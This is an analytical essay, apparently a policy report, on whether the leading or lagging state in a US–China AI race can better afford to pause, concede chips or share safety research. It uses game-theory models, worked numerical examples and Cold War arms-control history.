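In Patell and Guest's game, the United States is certain to gain a decisive advantage. A rival that doubts this is easier to reassure. Suppose again that domination would be 20 times as bad for China as a war. The table shows how likely American abuse would have to seem to China before China preferred to attack.

| Chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage | Highest tolerable chance that it would abuse the advantage |
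|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 12% | 42% |
| 5% | 100% |

The Chinese planner in the earlier example put the chance of an American advantage at 12 per cent and the chance of abuse at 50 per cent, and so would narrowly favour war. Modest measures that lowered the planner's estimated chance of abuse below 42 per cent would be enough to change the decision, even if the planner still did not trust the United States.

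A rival may also expect any advantage to be temporary. A promise would then have to last only until the rival caught up, and a few years under pressure would be a smaller loss than permanent domination. If that smaller loss were 10 times as bad as a war, China could tolerate a 10 per cent chance of it.

Doubt helps only if the rival's estimates are low, and they could rise quickly. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered what would happen if China reached AGI before any American company. How seriously they took responses that might destabilise relations with China depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. But he concedes that governments have little influence over these estimates compared with companies, which have strong reasons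 to promise investors a revolution.

### Riding out the shock

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive whatever AI brings, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to quickly counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is inspired by the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable as their strategies developed.

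In the calculation above, China's attack was certain to work. If the attack had only an even chance of stopping the American project, it would make sense only if China saw at least a 10 per cent chance of domination, rather than 5. A robust American AI industry would therefore discourage war even if China trusted the United States no more than before. If China could likewise withstand a shock from American AI, it would lose less by being behind and would need less reassurance.

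Building defences is attractive when a rival's aims can change, because the defences do not depend on who governs the rival. It also avoids the need for a penalty as large as the rival's potential gain. But defences would take time and money to build, and a breakthrough might come before they were ready.

A rival may see resilience as partly offensive. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge. A country that could absorb retaliation would also risk less by attacking, which is why the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Mueller thinks most measures to protect an AI industry would add little offensive power. Protecting hospitals and electricity grids from AI-enabled cyberattacks should worry a rival least, since it would leave that rival's nuclear deterrent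 intact. Dispersing data centres would worry the rival more, because it would make sabotage less effective as a way to stop a bid for dominance.

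## Who can better afford to go first, the leading state or the lagging one?

The leading state can stop for a while and still be ahead, which the lagging state cannot do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing frontier AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of other leading American AI companies soon supported the idea, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagreed, saying on 8 September that "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. He assumed that the leading country cannot risk stopping first.

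### What each side has to lose

The lagging state has more to fear from the leader than the leader has from it, so restraint by the leader addresses the larger fear. The leader's main risk in going first is that it may not regain its lead. Delaney points out that a small lead could expand rapidly once one country automates AI research, because each generation of AI would then speed up work on the next. A leader that paused just before that point might hand the advantage to its rival.

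The laggard has less to give up. If it promises not to build a system that it could not build anyway, it is presenting inability as restraint, and observers will suspect this, just as many attributed Gorbachev's troop cuts to a lack of money. But the laggard also has a worse fear, which is that the leader will use the time to get too far ahead to ever be caught.

Kydd's game gives some idea of how these differences affect a first step. The calculation for reversible steps, which halved a state's loss from being exploited, also fits a leader whose lead reduces that loss. For an exposed laggard, suppose the loss is double Kydd's figure. Trust is 0.2 in every row.

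| State taking the step | Loss if exploited | Separating steps | Largest later prize at which one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with room to spare | Half | 0.67 to 2.00 | 6.0 |
| Evenly matched state | As in Kydd's game | 0.40 to 0.67 | 3.3 |
| Exposed laggard | Double | 0.22 to 0.29 | 2.6 |

A vulnerable lagging state can show that it isn't expansionist by taking a fairly small step, because even that step would put an expansionist state in its position in more danger than the deception is worth. The leading state has to take a step about three times as large, but it can survive doing so.

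The last column favours the leader. If a laggard's expectation of overtaking raises the prize for exploiting a trusting rival by about 30 per cent from Kydd's figure of 2, no step the laggard can safely take will distinguish it from a state that is only pretending to be trustworthy. For a leader with a comfortable lead, the prize would have to triple before the same was true. It might triple if AI gave the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which is the power shift problem again.

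### How much of a lead a pause uses up

Let *L* be the lead in months, *p* the length of the leader's pause in months, and *r* the rival's pace during the pause as a fraction of its usual pace. If the two countries normally move at the same speed, the leader ends the pause with a lead of *L* − *rp*. The table shows the remaining lead after a six-month pause.

| Lead before the pause | Rival keeps its full pace (*r* = 1) | Rival slows to half pace (*r* = 0.5) |
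|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 9 months ahead |
| 8 months | 2 months ahead | 5 months ahead |
| 4 months | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead |

The leader can pause for up to *L*/*r* months without falling behind, where *L* is its lead in months and *r* is the rival's pace during the pause as a fraction of its usual pace. With an eight-month lead, that is eight months if the rival keeps its pace and sixteen if it slows by half.

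If the leading state slowed down, its rival might slow too, because some of the rival's progress comes from copying. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier through chip smuggling, access to American compute in foreign data centres, and *distillation*, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs (summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*). If American companies stopped producing better models, Chinese laboratories would have nothing newer to distil.

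This would take time. Chinese companies could go on copying every model released before the pause, so *r* would probably start near 1 and fall as they caught up. The leader would therefore lose nearly a month of its lead for each month of a short pause, and the monthly loss would shrink only in a long one. A low *r* makes pausing easier for a peaceful leader, but it also makes a pause less reassuring, because an expansionist leader could pause more easily too.

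If the laggard pauses instead, the gap grows from *L* to *L* + *p*, so a six-month pause turns an eight-month gap into a fourteen-month one. The laggard could close some of the added gap by copying what the leader built in the meantime, but only if the leader kept releasing its models. A laggard that expects the leader to become more secretive should be much more reluctant to pause.

### How large the American lead is

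The lead in models looks small. The state-run China Daily's October figure was about 3 per cent. It measures performance rather than time, so it cannot go directly into the formula, but such a narrow gap suggests a lead of months more than years.

The United States has a very large lead in chips. The Decoder reports that an analysis cited in Anthropic's paper put the total compute of the chips made by Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with Chinese developers and wants stricter export controls. The comparison also leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own, rent or smuggle. Still, Bessent also thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips.

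Each month of lead is also becoming more valuable. The Center for American Progress urged the Trump administration to test the opening for talks with China because of the technology's "breathtaking rate of progress", and automated research would make it faster still. Suppose the gap between two countries equals eight months of work at last year's pace, and both now work twice as fast. If the leader pauses, the rival can close that gap in four months. A six-month pause would leave the leader two months behind if the rival kept its full pace, and one month ahead if the rival slowed by half. A pause that looked safe when the leader first considered it may no longer be safe by the time it starts, so a government that intends to go first has a reason to do it early.

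### Does a smaller lead make the race more dangerous?

Using up a lead on reassurance has a second drawback, because the leader could use it for safety instead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states that each decide how much of their capability to give up for safety. The state that performs better is more likely to win the race. The winner deploys the technology and, if it skimped on safety, may cause a disaster that hurts both states. *Enmity*, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much worse it is for a state to see its rival win than to win itself.

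The result is simplest when the better performer always wins and each state knows the other's capability. The leader's safety, meaning its chance of avoiding a disaster, then equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The lead is measured relative to the performance a state would give up to be completely safe, so complete safety would use up a lead of exactly 1.

| Lead | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.9 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.45 |
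|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.27 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 0% |

In this model, the leader invests more in safety than the laggard, by exactly the size of its lead. A pause that cut the lead from 0.45 to 0.27 would therefore make a disaster more likely if enmity stayed the same. But if the pause also halved enmity, the chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. Whether the leader can safely go first therefore depends partly on whether pausing reduces enmity.

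These figures are for the extreme case, in which a small advantage settles the race. When luck matters more, both states usually take fewer risks.

By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) finds that a close race can be safer. In its model, states learn more about the technology over time and can wait to use it until they understand it. A laggard that hates losing, and whose cruder version has a fair chance of working, will take the risk of using it at once. Catching up would reduce the danger by letting it compete with a version it understood better. But a laggard that is less hostile, or too far behind to win by cutting corners, waits until it catches up, so narrowing its gap increases the danger.

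In this model, whether a gap or a tie is riskier depends on enmity multiplied by the performance of the laggard's current technology. A gap is riskier when this product is above a certain threshold, and a tie is riskier when it is below, though neither state takes any risk when the product is very low. A leader considering a pause would need to know where the product falls. China's models are close enough to American ones to count as capable, so much depends on how hostile the two governments are to each other. Lower enmity never raises the risk in this model, whatever the two states' relative positions.

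Both results assume that each state knows who is ahead, and governments have been badly wrong about that. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that by 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. American officials had acted as if their country were behind while it was on its way to a commanding lead. In AI, a government that exaggerates its progress to impress investors or rivals could provoke a similar rush to catch up.

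### When stopping first is in the leader's own interest

Fudenberg and Koh make the clearest case for the leader to stop first. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. The chance of a disaster that would end both companies' profits depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research. A pause by the follower would not reduce that chance, because its system is not the most advanced one. So in what they call the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races, and the leader stops once it is far enough ahead of safety research. The leader then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up.

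This outcome requires the danger to be large enough. If it is small, both companies race. If it is moderate, either racing or pacing can be stable, and if it is large, only pacing is stable. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. However, the companies in their model lose profit gradually as a rival advances, and neither can use a lead to dominate the other. A government that feared domination would find it much harder to hold back while its rival raced.

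Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company that can hide new capabilities before deploying them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) analyses companies that would each stop only if the other did. When they cannot observe each other well, the race becomes a *war of attrition*, in which each holds out, hoping the other will give way first.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between America and China more pessimistically. It begins with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. In that game neither can safely go first, whichever is ahead. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated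 rounds is surprising, since repetition is the usual explanation for cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Root's model allows cooperation once it includes a shared risk that builds up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model stops for much the same reason, so it does not need to trust its rival. A leader that fears the technology may well go first, but its rival will learn more about that fear than about the leader's plans for the rival.

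### How people play when they are ahead or behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a simple AI race on people. In each round, paired players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last.

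The researchers had expected people to play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. Players mostly copied each other. After an opponent's unsafe move, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly 80 to 90 per cent higher.

Each step of lead also reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter when both players had just played safe. This supports the idea that a leader can relax, but the estimate was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out players' first moves. Being ahead did not have the same effect among players who had just chosen unsafe development, so a leader that is already racing may keep racing.

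Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Their players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a state that takes risks with AI may harm everyone.

The lagging state fears that the leader will exploit any concession. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) reports an experiment in which GRIT increased cooperation even among participants who chose second and could easily have exploited the other player's conciliation. That is somewhat reassuring, but being exposed for one round differs from being weak, and neither player in the experiment could shut the other out permanently.

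Unequal power does not always make bargaining fail. *The Role of Power Imbalance for the Emergence of Conflict* describes an experiment in which two players of unequal strength bargained before a costly contest. When a proposal came from outside, a larger imbalance did not significantly change how often they fought. The United States and China have no outside party that could make such proposals about AI.

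### The leader may also be the rising state

Brandon Yoder's work on rising and declining states initially seems to favour the laggard going first. Yoder argues that a declining state has less need to prove its future intentions, because it will become less able to hurt others and has already shown what it wants through its behaviour at the height of its power. Observers most want to know the intentions of the rising state, which may be behaving well only until it is stronger.

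If China is rising in AI, its restraint would answer the more important question, but Americans would be slow to believe it. It is hard to tell, however, which state is rising. China has narrowed the gap in models, but Huawei's share of compute is forecast to fall. If automated research widened the American lead, the United States would be both the leader and the rising state. Its restraint would then be the most valuable to China but, for Yoder's reason, hard to believe.

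A rising state may also hold back from cooperating without being hostile. Yoder gives the example of *free-riding*, in which a state shares a stronger state's goals but leaves it the burden of pursuing them. A laggard that does not reciprocate a pause might be hostile, or it might be content to let the leader do the work of making the technology safer, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Osgood's advice to keep the initiatives going for a while makes more sense if free-riding is likely.

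In *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, Yoder (2019) gives a separate reason for the stronger state to move first. A declining state can test a rising one by withdrawing from a region, and it learns most if it does so early, while it is still strong. By the same reasoning, the United States should test China with a chip concession while the US lead is still wide enough to survive a bad result.

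Yoder's alternative, limited containment, suits a leading state that is afraid to relax anything. In his model, it makes cooperation informative enough to avert a preventive war even during a large shift in power.

Kyle Haynes's work on time horizons complicates this for the lagging state. Haynes finds that observers have more trouble judging how much a state sacrificed by sending a signal when they don't know how patient it is. A six-month pause would be a real sacrifice for a Chinese government that wanted results within a year or two but a small one for a government content to overtake the United States in the 2040s, and American analysts couldn't tell which it was from the pause alone.

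### When each country leads in something different

The United States is ahead in models and chips, but China generates more than twice as much electricity. In 2024 Chinese factories also installed more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. CNAS finds that AGI is less of a "North Star" for China's AI community than for Silicon Valley, so Beijing may care more about leading in the use of AI than about having the best model.

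| Field | Who leads | Who can better afford a first step there |
|---|---|---|
| Models | United States, narrowly | The United States, but only for a short pause |
| Chips | United States, by a wide margin | The United States |
| Electricity | China | China, though the step would say little while it lacks chips |
| Deployment | China in factories; elsewhere it varies | Whichever country leads in the use concerned |

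A state sacrifices much only by giving up a resource whose shortage is already holding it back. If China capped the electricity for its AI data centres, it would lose little as long as it had too few chips to use the power. The same cap might hurt the United States badly, because it has the chips but still has to find power for them.

The United States has the most room to make concessions on chips. Suppose, for simplicity, that American companies get all of Nvidia's output, worth 100 units of compute, and Chinese companies get only Huawei's 4. If the United States sold China 5 units, it would give up a twentieth of its supply and more than double China's. Its advantage would drop from 25 to 1 to a little under 11 to 1. The sale would be generous if China were acting out of fear, but dangerous if it were expansionist. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access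 to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

China could start by making its companies stop distilling American models. It would be giving up something it needs, and American developers could partly check that it had, because distillation usually takes many queries to their systems. The United States would also lose less of its lead by pausing. If this step cut *r* from 1 to 0.5, the United States would keep five months of an eight-month lead after a six-month pause, instead of two. But China would be accepting a slower pace before it knew whether the United States would pause, so it would probably want some chips first.

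## What does a leader pay at home for conceding to an AI rival?

A president who sold China better chips would face opposition in Congress as well as the risk that China was hostile. Opposition at home deters leaders from conceding, but it can also make a concession more believable, because a rival that sees a leader defy voters, generals or party colleagues may decide that the leader is serious. Bowen thinks American officials reasoned this way about Gorbachev.

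A leader's willingness to accept political damage at home is still imperfect evidence of a state's aims. It shows that the leader badly wants something, but an expansionist leader might also accept a few bad months at home to win a rival's trust. Critics might even forgive that leader once the deception succeeded. The evidence is stronger when the leader does something that would hinder a later attack, such as dismissing the generals who would have to plan it.

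### Why Nixon could go to China

Richard Nixon built his career on anti-communism, yet in 1972 he visited Beijing and began to end two decades of hostility. The usual explanation is that voters know less about a rival than their leader does, so they judge a deal partly by who makes it. A *dove*, who prefers compromise, might make a deal even with a rival that would cheat. A *hawk*, who prefers pressure, would make a deal only for a good reason, so voters are more willing to believe a hawk who says a deal is safe.

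*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz, 2005) models two states, neither of which knows at first what the other wants, that spend two periods learning whether they can cooperate. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) credits Schultz with pointing out another advantage for hawks. A hawk who tries diplomacy can win votes by moving towards the political centre, while a dove may have to act tough to avoid looking soft.

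Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea in survey experiments on Americans. Respondents read that a president was either withdrawing troops as a peaceful gesture towards China or leaving things as they were. Withdrawing troops raised disapproval of either kind of president, by about 35 percentage points for a dove and 12 for a hawk, according to Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban*. The hawk still fared better after respondents learned that China had either responded with friendship or taken advantage.

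Real approval ratings show a different pattern from the experiments. Gillespie, in *The Dove's Advantage*, examined 128 leaders in 31 countries between 1975 and 2018 and found no advantage for hawks who departed from their earlier aggressive positions. Leaders of every ideology gained support as they became more willing to compromise. The results may differ partly because real leaders choose when to compromise. Goldfien cites research suggesting that dovish presidents approach rivals when they are comfortably ahead in the polls, which would hide the support they would have lost at a worse time. The experiments avoid that problem, but people who read a few paragraphs about an imaginary president may react more strongly than they would in ordinary politics.

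### The price of a treaty

Doves do sometimes make deals with rivals. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that they can get the same agreements through the Senate as hawks but have to pay more for them. In their model, a politician values military spending according to

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*)

where *m* is the share of national resources the country spends on its military and *f* is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for everything else, and the fraction is the country's share of international influence. A hawk has a high *g*, which means caring more about influence.

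In an example with invented numbers, the country spends 0.30 and its rival 0.20. A treaty would cut the country's spending to 0.25 and its rival's to 0.10, but the rival might cheat and keep spending 0.20.

| President | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (*g* = 1.8) | 1.78 | 2.04 | 1.75 |
| Dove (*g* = 0.8) | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.19 |

The hawk would sign only if the rival was going to comply, but the dove wanted to spend less anyway and would sign regardless. A senator who cannot judge the rival can therefore rely on the hawk's signature but not the dove's.

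A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a senator who knows the subject and is known to be tough. That senator can ask for a concession in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement is still informative after this trade, because the senator would have demanded much more to support a dangerous treaty, and colleagues can see what the president gave.

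Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of nuclear agreements with Moscow, each pair signed by a Republican and then a Democrat.

| Agreement | President | What the president offered at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nixon | New submarines and bombers that he wanted anyway | Senate approved both 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Defence budget growth of about 4 per cent, up from 3 | Withdrawn after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
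| Moscow Treaty (SORT), 2002 | George W. Bush | Very little | Senate approved it unanimously |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | Senate approved it 71–26 |

The last pair is more informative because the two treaties had broadly similar terms. But New START also needed a new inspection system, and by then Russia had invaded Georgia (in 2008) and the Senate had become more partisan. Kreps and colleagues accept that a senator who distrusts a dove will behave the same way as one who just wants a Democratic president to fail. Four cases cannot separate these causes, but they show that a dove may have to give up a lot at home for a treaty.

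Deals made to win votes at home can also weaken the reassurance. A president who cuts one kind of weapon but funds another to get the treaty approved has disarmed less than the treaty suggests. Kreps and colleagues found no sign that Moscow objected to the extra spending that Carter and Obama offered, perhaps because it expected arms control to push military effort into other areas. A more frightened rival might object.

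### Whose gesture does the rival believe?

If doves suffer more politically at home for the same concession, foreigners should find their concessions more convincing. They do seem to, but the political harm may not be the reason. In 2021, 2,186 Americans read about a Russian leader who closed one of his seven military bases in the Arctic, where the United States was the stronger power. About 30 per cent favoured closing American bases in return if the leader was a hawk, and about 46 per cent if he was a dove. They were also 31 percentage points more likely to think the leader really wanted peace if he was a dove. Closing five bases instead of one did not significantly narrow the gap.

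Survey respondents weren't told what either leader lost in Russia by making the gesture, so they were judging each leader by his reputation. A hawkish reputation helps a leader at home because voters want to know whether the rival can be trusted, and a hawk's assurance on that is more reliable. But it hurts him abroad, where the rival is trying to decide whether to trust him.

A similar survey described an Arctic where Russia was stronger and would still be stronger after closing one base. Fewer than 20 per cent of respondents supported an American concession in return, whether the Russian leader was a hawk or a dove. A state that is behind in AI may likewise believe that the stronger state's leader is sincere and still refuse to weaken itself further.

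Goldfien argues that the best combination is a hawk who answers to voters and a dove who does not, like Reagan with Gorbachev or Begin with Sadat. The hawk can persuade a doubtful public, and the dove is free to take bold steps. Mao reportedly told Nixon that he preferred dealing with rightists because they could do what the left only talked about. Both of Goldfien's main cases succeeded, however, so they show how such a pairing can work but not how often it fails.

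### Starting with policy at home

A state can also reassure a rival through domestic reforms, such as releasing political prisoners or freeing the press. These are safer for a frightened state than cutting missiles because the result depends much less on what the rival does next.

Kydd's payoffs give a rough idea of how much this matters. Let *β* be the share of a policy's payoff that depends only on the state's own preferences. Suppose a security-seeking state values the reassuring policy at 2 for its own sake and the alternative at 1, and is certain that its rival will exploit the reassuring policy. The reassuring policy is then worth 2*β* − (1 − *β*), and the alternative is worth *β*. The reassuring policy is at least as good if *β* is at least one half, whatever the level of trust. This holds for a reform of any size, so the state does not have to find a step of the right size.

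Gorbachev's early reforms fit this reasoning. He released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, and George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's severest critics. Gorbachev also loosened censorship and let more Soviet Jews emigrate. Reagan withdrew his "evil empire" description in May 1988, seven months before Gorbachev announced the troop cuts. But the INF Treaty had already been signed by then, so the reforms cannot fully explain the change.

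Even an illiberal domestic policy can reassure a rival if the rival sees a link between the policy and the state's aims abroad. Washington became friendlier to the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser when he cracked down on communists in 1958.

That link is weak for most AI rules. Suppose trust is 0.2, and 60 per cent of security-seeking governments would pass a strict law on testing AI models, compared with 50 per cent of expansionist ones, which also want their systems to be safe. Passing the law would raise trust only to 0.23. If the same 60 per cent of security-seeking governments but only 10 per cent of expansionist ones would accept another reform, such as real limits on the leader's power to use AI weapons, accepting it would raise trust to 0.6. But limits on weapons affect the military balance, so they lack some of the safety that makes domestic reform attractive.

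### The fight over chips

Support for selling chips to China depends on more than whether someone is a hawk or a dove. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it, while Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, supported it. Congress left the act out of the final bill in December.

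Trump's officials also disagreed with each other about selling chips to China. The Wall Street Journal reported that before his October 2025 meeting with Xi, several of them, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, advised him not to allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, argued that selling chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

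In early December senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act to bar the government for 30 months from loosening the controls. Days later Trump approved sales of the H200, a less advanced chip than Blackwell. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip exports much as it can block arms sales.

A Chinese analyst could therefore see that Trump had gone against much of his own party, which makes the H200 decision somewhat better evidence of goodwill than the sales revenue alone would suggest. But the decision also pleased a very valuable American company, and Sacks argued that it would keep China dependent, a rationale that an expansionist president could fully accept.

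A larger chip concession would probably be harder to make now. Ng reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, just after the Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists Washington's changing politics among the threats to the truce with China. The change of majority is unlikely to help much, because members of both parties distrust chip sales.

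Farm exports are much easier. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that both governments might start with something simple, like agricultural trade, to build trust, and that a deal could help Trump in farming states. But that benefit makes the deal a poor signal, since a leader gains votes from it whatever his plans for AI.

### Is slowing AI the same as conceding to China?

Most Americans say in polls that AI is moving too fast. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Neither answer implies support for helping China. Selling China more chips would speed up Chinese AI without slowing American AI, so someone worried about both China and the pace of AI would have good reason to oppose it.

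A president could present a training pause as protection for Americans, which should lose less support at home than a chip sale would. Opponents would answer, as Bessent did in September, that China would not pause. Public support would then depend on which description people accepted, and general poll questions about the speed of AI cannot show that. Beijing would also learn less from a pause that was popular in the United States, because a government might adopt it just to please voters.

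Public support may also fail to reduce what senators ask for in exchange for their votes. Just before the vote on New START, most Americans favoured the treaty, but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it, and only 32 per cent of the Republican senators who voted supported it. A treaty to pause AI training would need the same two-thirds majority. Senators with the deciding votes might ask for tighter chip controls or more money for military AI, and either would undo some of the reassurance.

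By the logic of Nixon's trip to China, a president known for wanting to win the AI race would have the best chance of getting a pause approved. Trump has that reputation because he has been reluctant to add guardrails. If he said a pause was safe, senators could not easily attribute his view to a general dislike of AI. But the same reputation might make Chinese officials suspect a trick.

### What a Chinese leader would pay

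Xi faces no voters, but a concession could still hurt him at home. Gorbachev faced a coup, and Sadat was murdered after making peace with Israel. A Chinese pause might anger military officers who want AI weapons, or officials who have spent years trying to end the country's reliance on American technology.

Goldfien expects a hawkish reputation to help a leader little with senior officials in an autocracy. They often know as much about the rival as the leader does, so they do not need to infer from a hawk's behaviour that a deal is safe. In his theory, the autocrat best placed to make peace is a dove who can push hardliners aside. Xi may have the power to do that, but if he does it easily, the concession does him little political harm at home and is weaker evidence of how much he wants a deal.

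Outsiders would also struggle to see how much political damage a concession did to a leader at home. Chinese analysts could read the arguments in Congress about H200 sales, but China's leaders argue in private. Dismissals of senior officials can offer a clue. In September 1988 Gorbachev removed several conservatives from high office, and a senior CIA analyst later said that after that year it was hard to write off his reforms as talk. A dismissal in Beijing is harder to interpret, because it might concern corruption or personal loyalty. A government that controls its press could also stage opposition to make an easy concession look politically difficult. American officials would do better to judge a Chinese concession by the compute or time China gave up, which they have some chance of measuring.

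### Would a successor keep the bargain?

A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, and Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to do so more often as they have to give up more to get treaties ratified. But the next president can abandon such an agreement unilaterally. Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a treaty, and Trump left it in 2018.

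Agreements with broad support have survived a change of party in the White House. George H. W. Bush signed START II in January 1993, just before leaving office, and the Senate approved it 87–4 under Bill Clinton. Lyndon Johnson's administration signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Senate approved it under Nixon. The money or weapons that a dove grants to win votes for ratification may therefore also help the agreement last, since senators who endorsed it would have to explain a change of mind.

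A hawkish successor might also keep an agreement but demand better terms. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models bargaining before and after an election and finds that hawks have more leverage to renegotiate because they can credibly threaten to walk away. If voters choose candidates with this leverage in mind, a hawk in office may reject deals that would benefit both countries and, in extreme cases, accept worse deals than a dove would.

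This makes the timing of an American concession important to China. A six-month pause that began in early 2027 would end well before the 2028 presidential election, so Trump could complete it himself. A promise to limit training for five years would pass to a successor whose views nobody yet knows. Xi has no term limit, which makes his promises look steadier, but it also leaves Washington with no set date for when a successor would inherit them.

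## Does sharing AI safety research reassure a rival?

Sharing a safety method can't be undone once a rival has learned it, whereas a later president can end a training pause. Sharing safety research would probably also do a president less political damage at home than selling chips. It could make the rival's AI less likely to cause an accident, and it could persuade the rival that the state sharing the research has peaceful aims. Persuading the rival is much harder, because an expansionist state also has a reason to share. It too would suffer if a rival's system ran out of control and the damage crossed borders.

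This example uses invented numbers to show when sharing research would reveal a state's intentions. Suppose a piece of research would prevent accidents, a benefit worth 3 units to the state that shares it, whatever its aims. The research might also help the rival catch up. For each month of lead lost, a security-seeking state loses 1 unit, but an expansionist state loses 4 because it plans to use its lead.

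| Lead lost by sharing | Security-seeking state's net gain | Expansionist state's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| 1 month | 2 | −1 |
| 4 months | −1 | −13 |

The research that is safest to share is poor evidence of intent, because both kinds of state would share research that doesn't shorten their lead. Sharing distinguishes the two only if it shortens the sharer's lead by between 0.75 and 3 months. If being trusted were worth 2 more units to both kinds of state, those limits would rise to 1.25 and 5 months.

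How much sharing reassures a rival also depends on whom the accident would hurt. If trust is 0.2, and 90 per cent of security-seeking governments and 85 per cent of expansionist ones would share a method for preventing a global disaster, sharing it would raise trust only to 0.21. An expansionist government would have less reason to fix a fault that threatened only the rival's hospitals. If 60 per cent of security-seeking governments but only 20 per cent of expansionist ones would share that fix, sharing it would raise trust from 0.2 to 0.43. Sharing the fix would also give away something useful if Jackson is right that a modest advantage in resilience can grow into a decisive one.

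### Locks on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s and explained the idea to the Soviet Union. John McNaughton, a Pentagon lawyer, described it in a public speech in Michigan in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which draws on research by Jeffrey Ding, the United States shared basic designs because both countries would clearly benefit from preventing an accidental war. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

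Even an expansionist United States would have shared the idea, because a missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer could have destroyed an American city. But the disclosure did address a narrower Soviet fear about the nuclear weapons that the United States kept in Europe for use by allied forces, including West Germany's. The locks made it harder for an ally to fire one without American permission. Moscow could therefore learn something about who controlled the weapons, but very little about what Washington meant to do with them.

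The disclosure's effect on Soviet safety is uncertain. Soviet forces later had their own blocking devices, but Soviet leaders already wanted tight political control of their weapons and might have developed the devices anyway. There is also no good evidence that the disclosure changed Soviet opinion of American aims. Relations improved in 1963, but Kennedy's speech, the test ban and lingering fear from the missile crisis explain that better.

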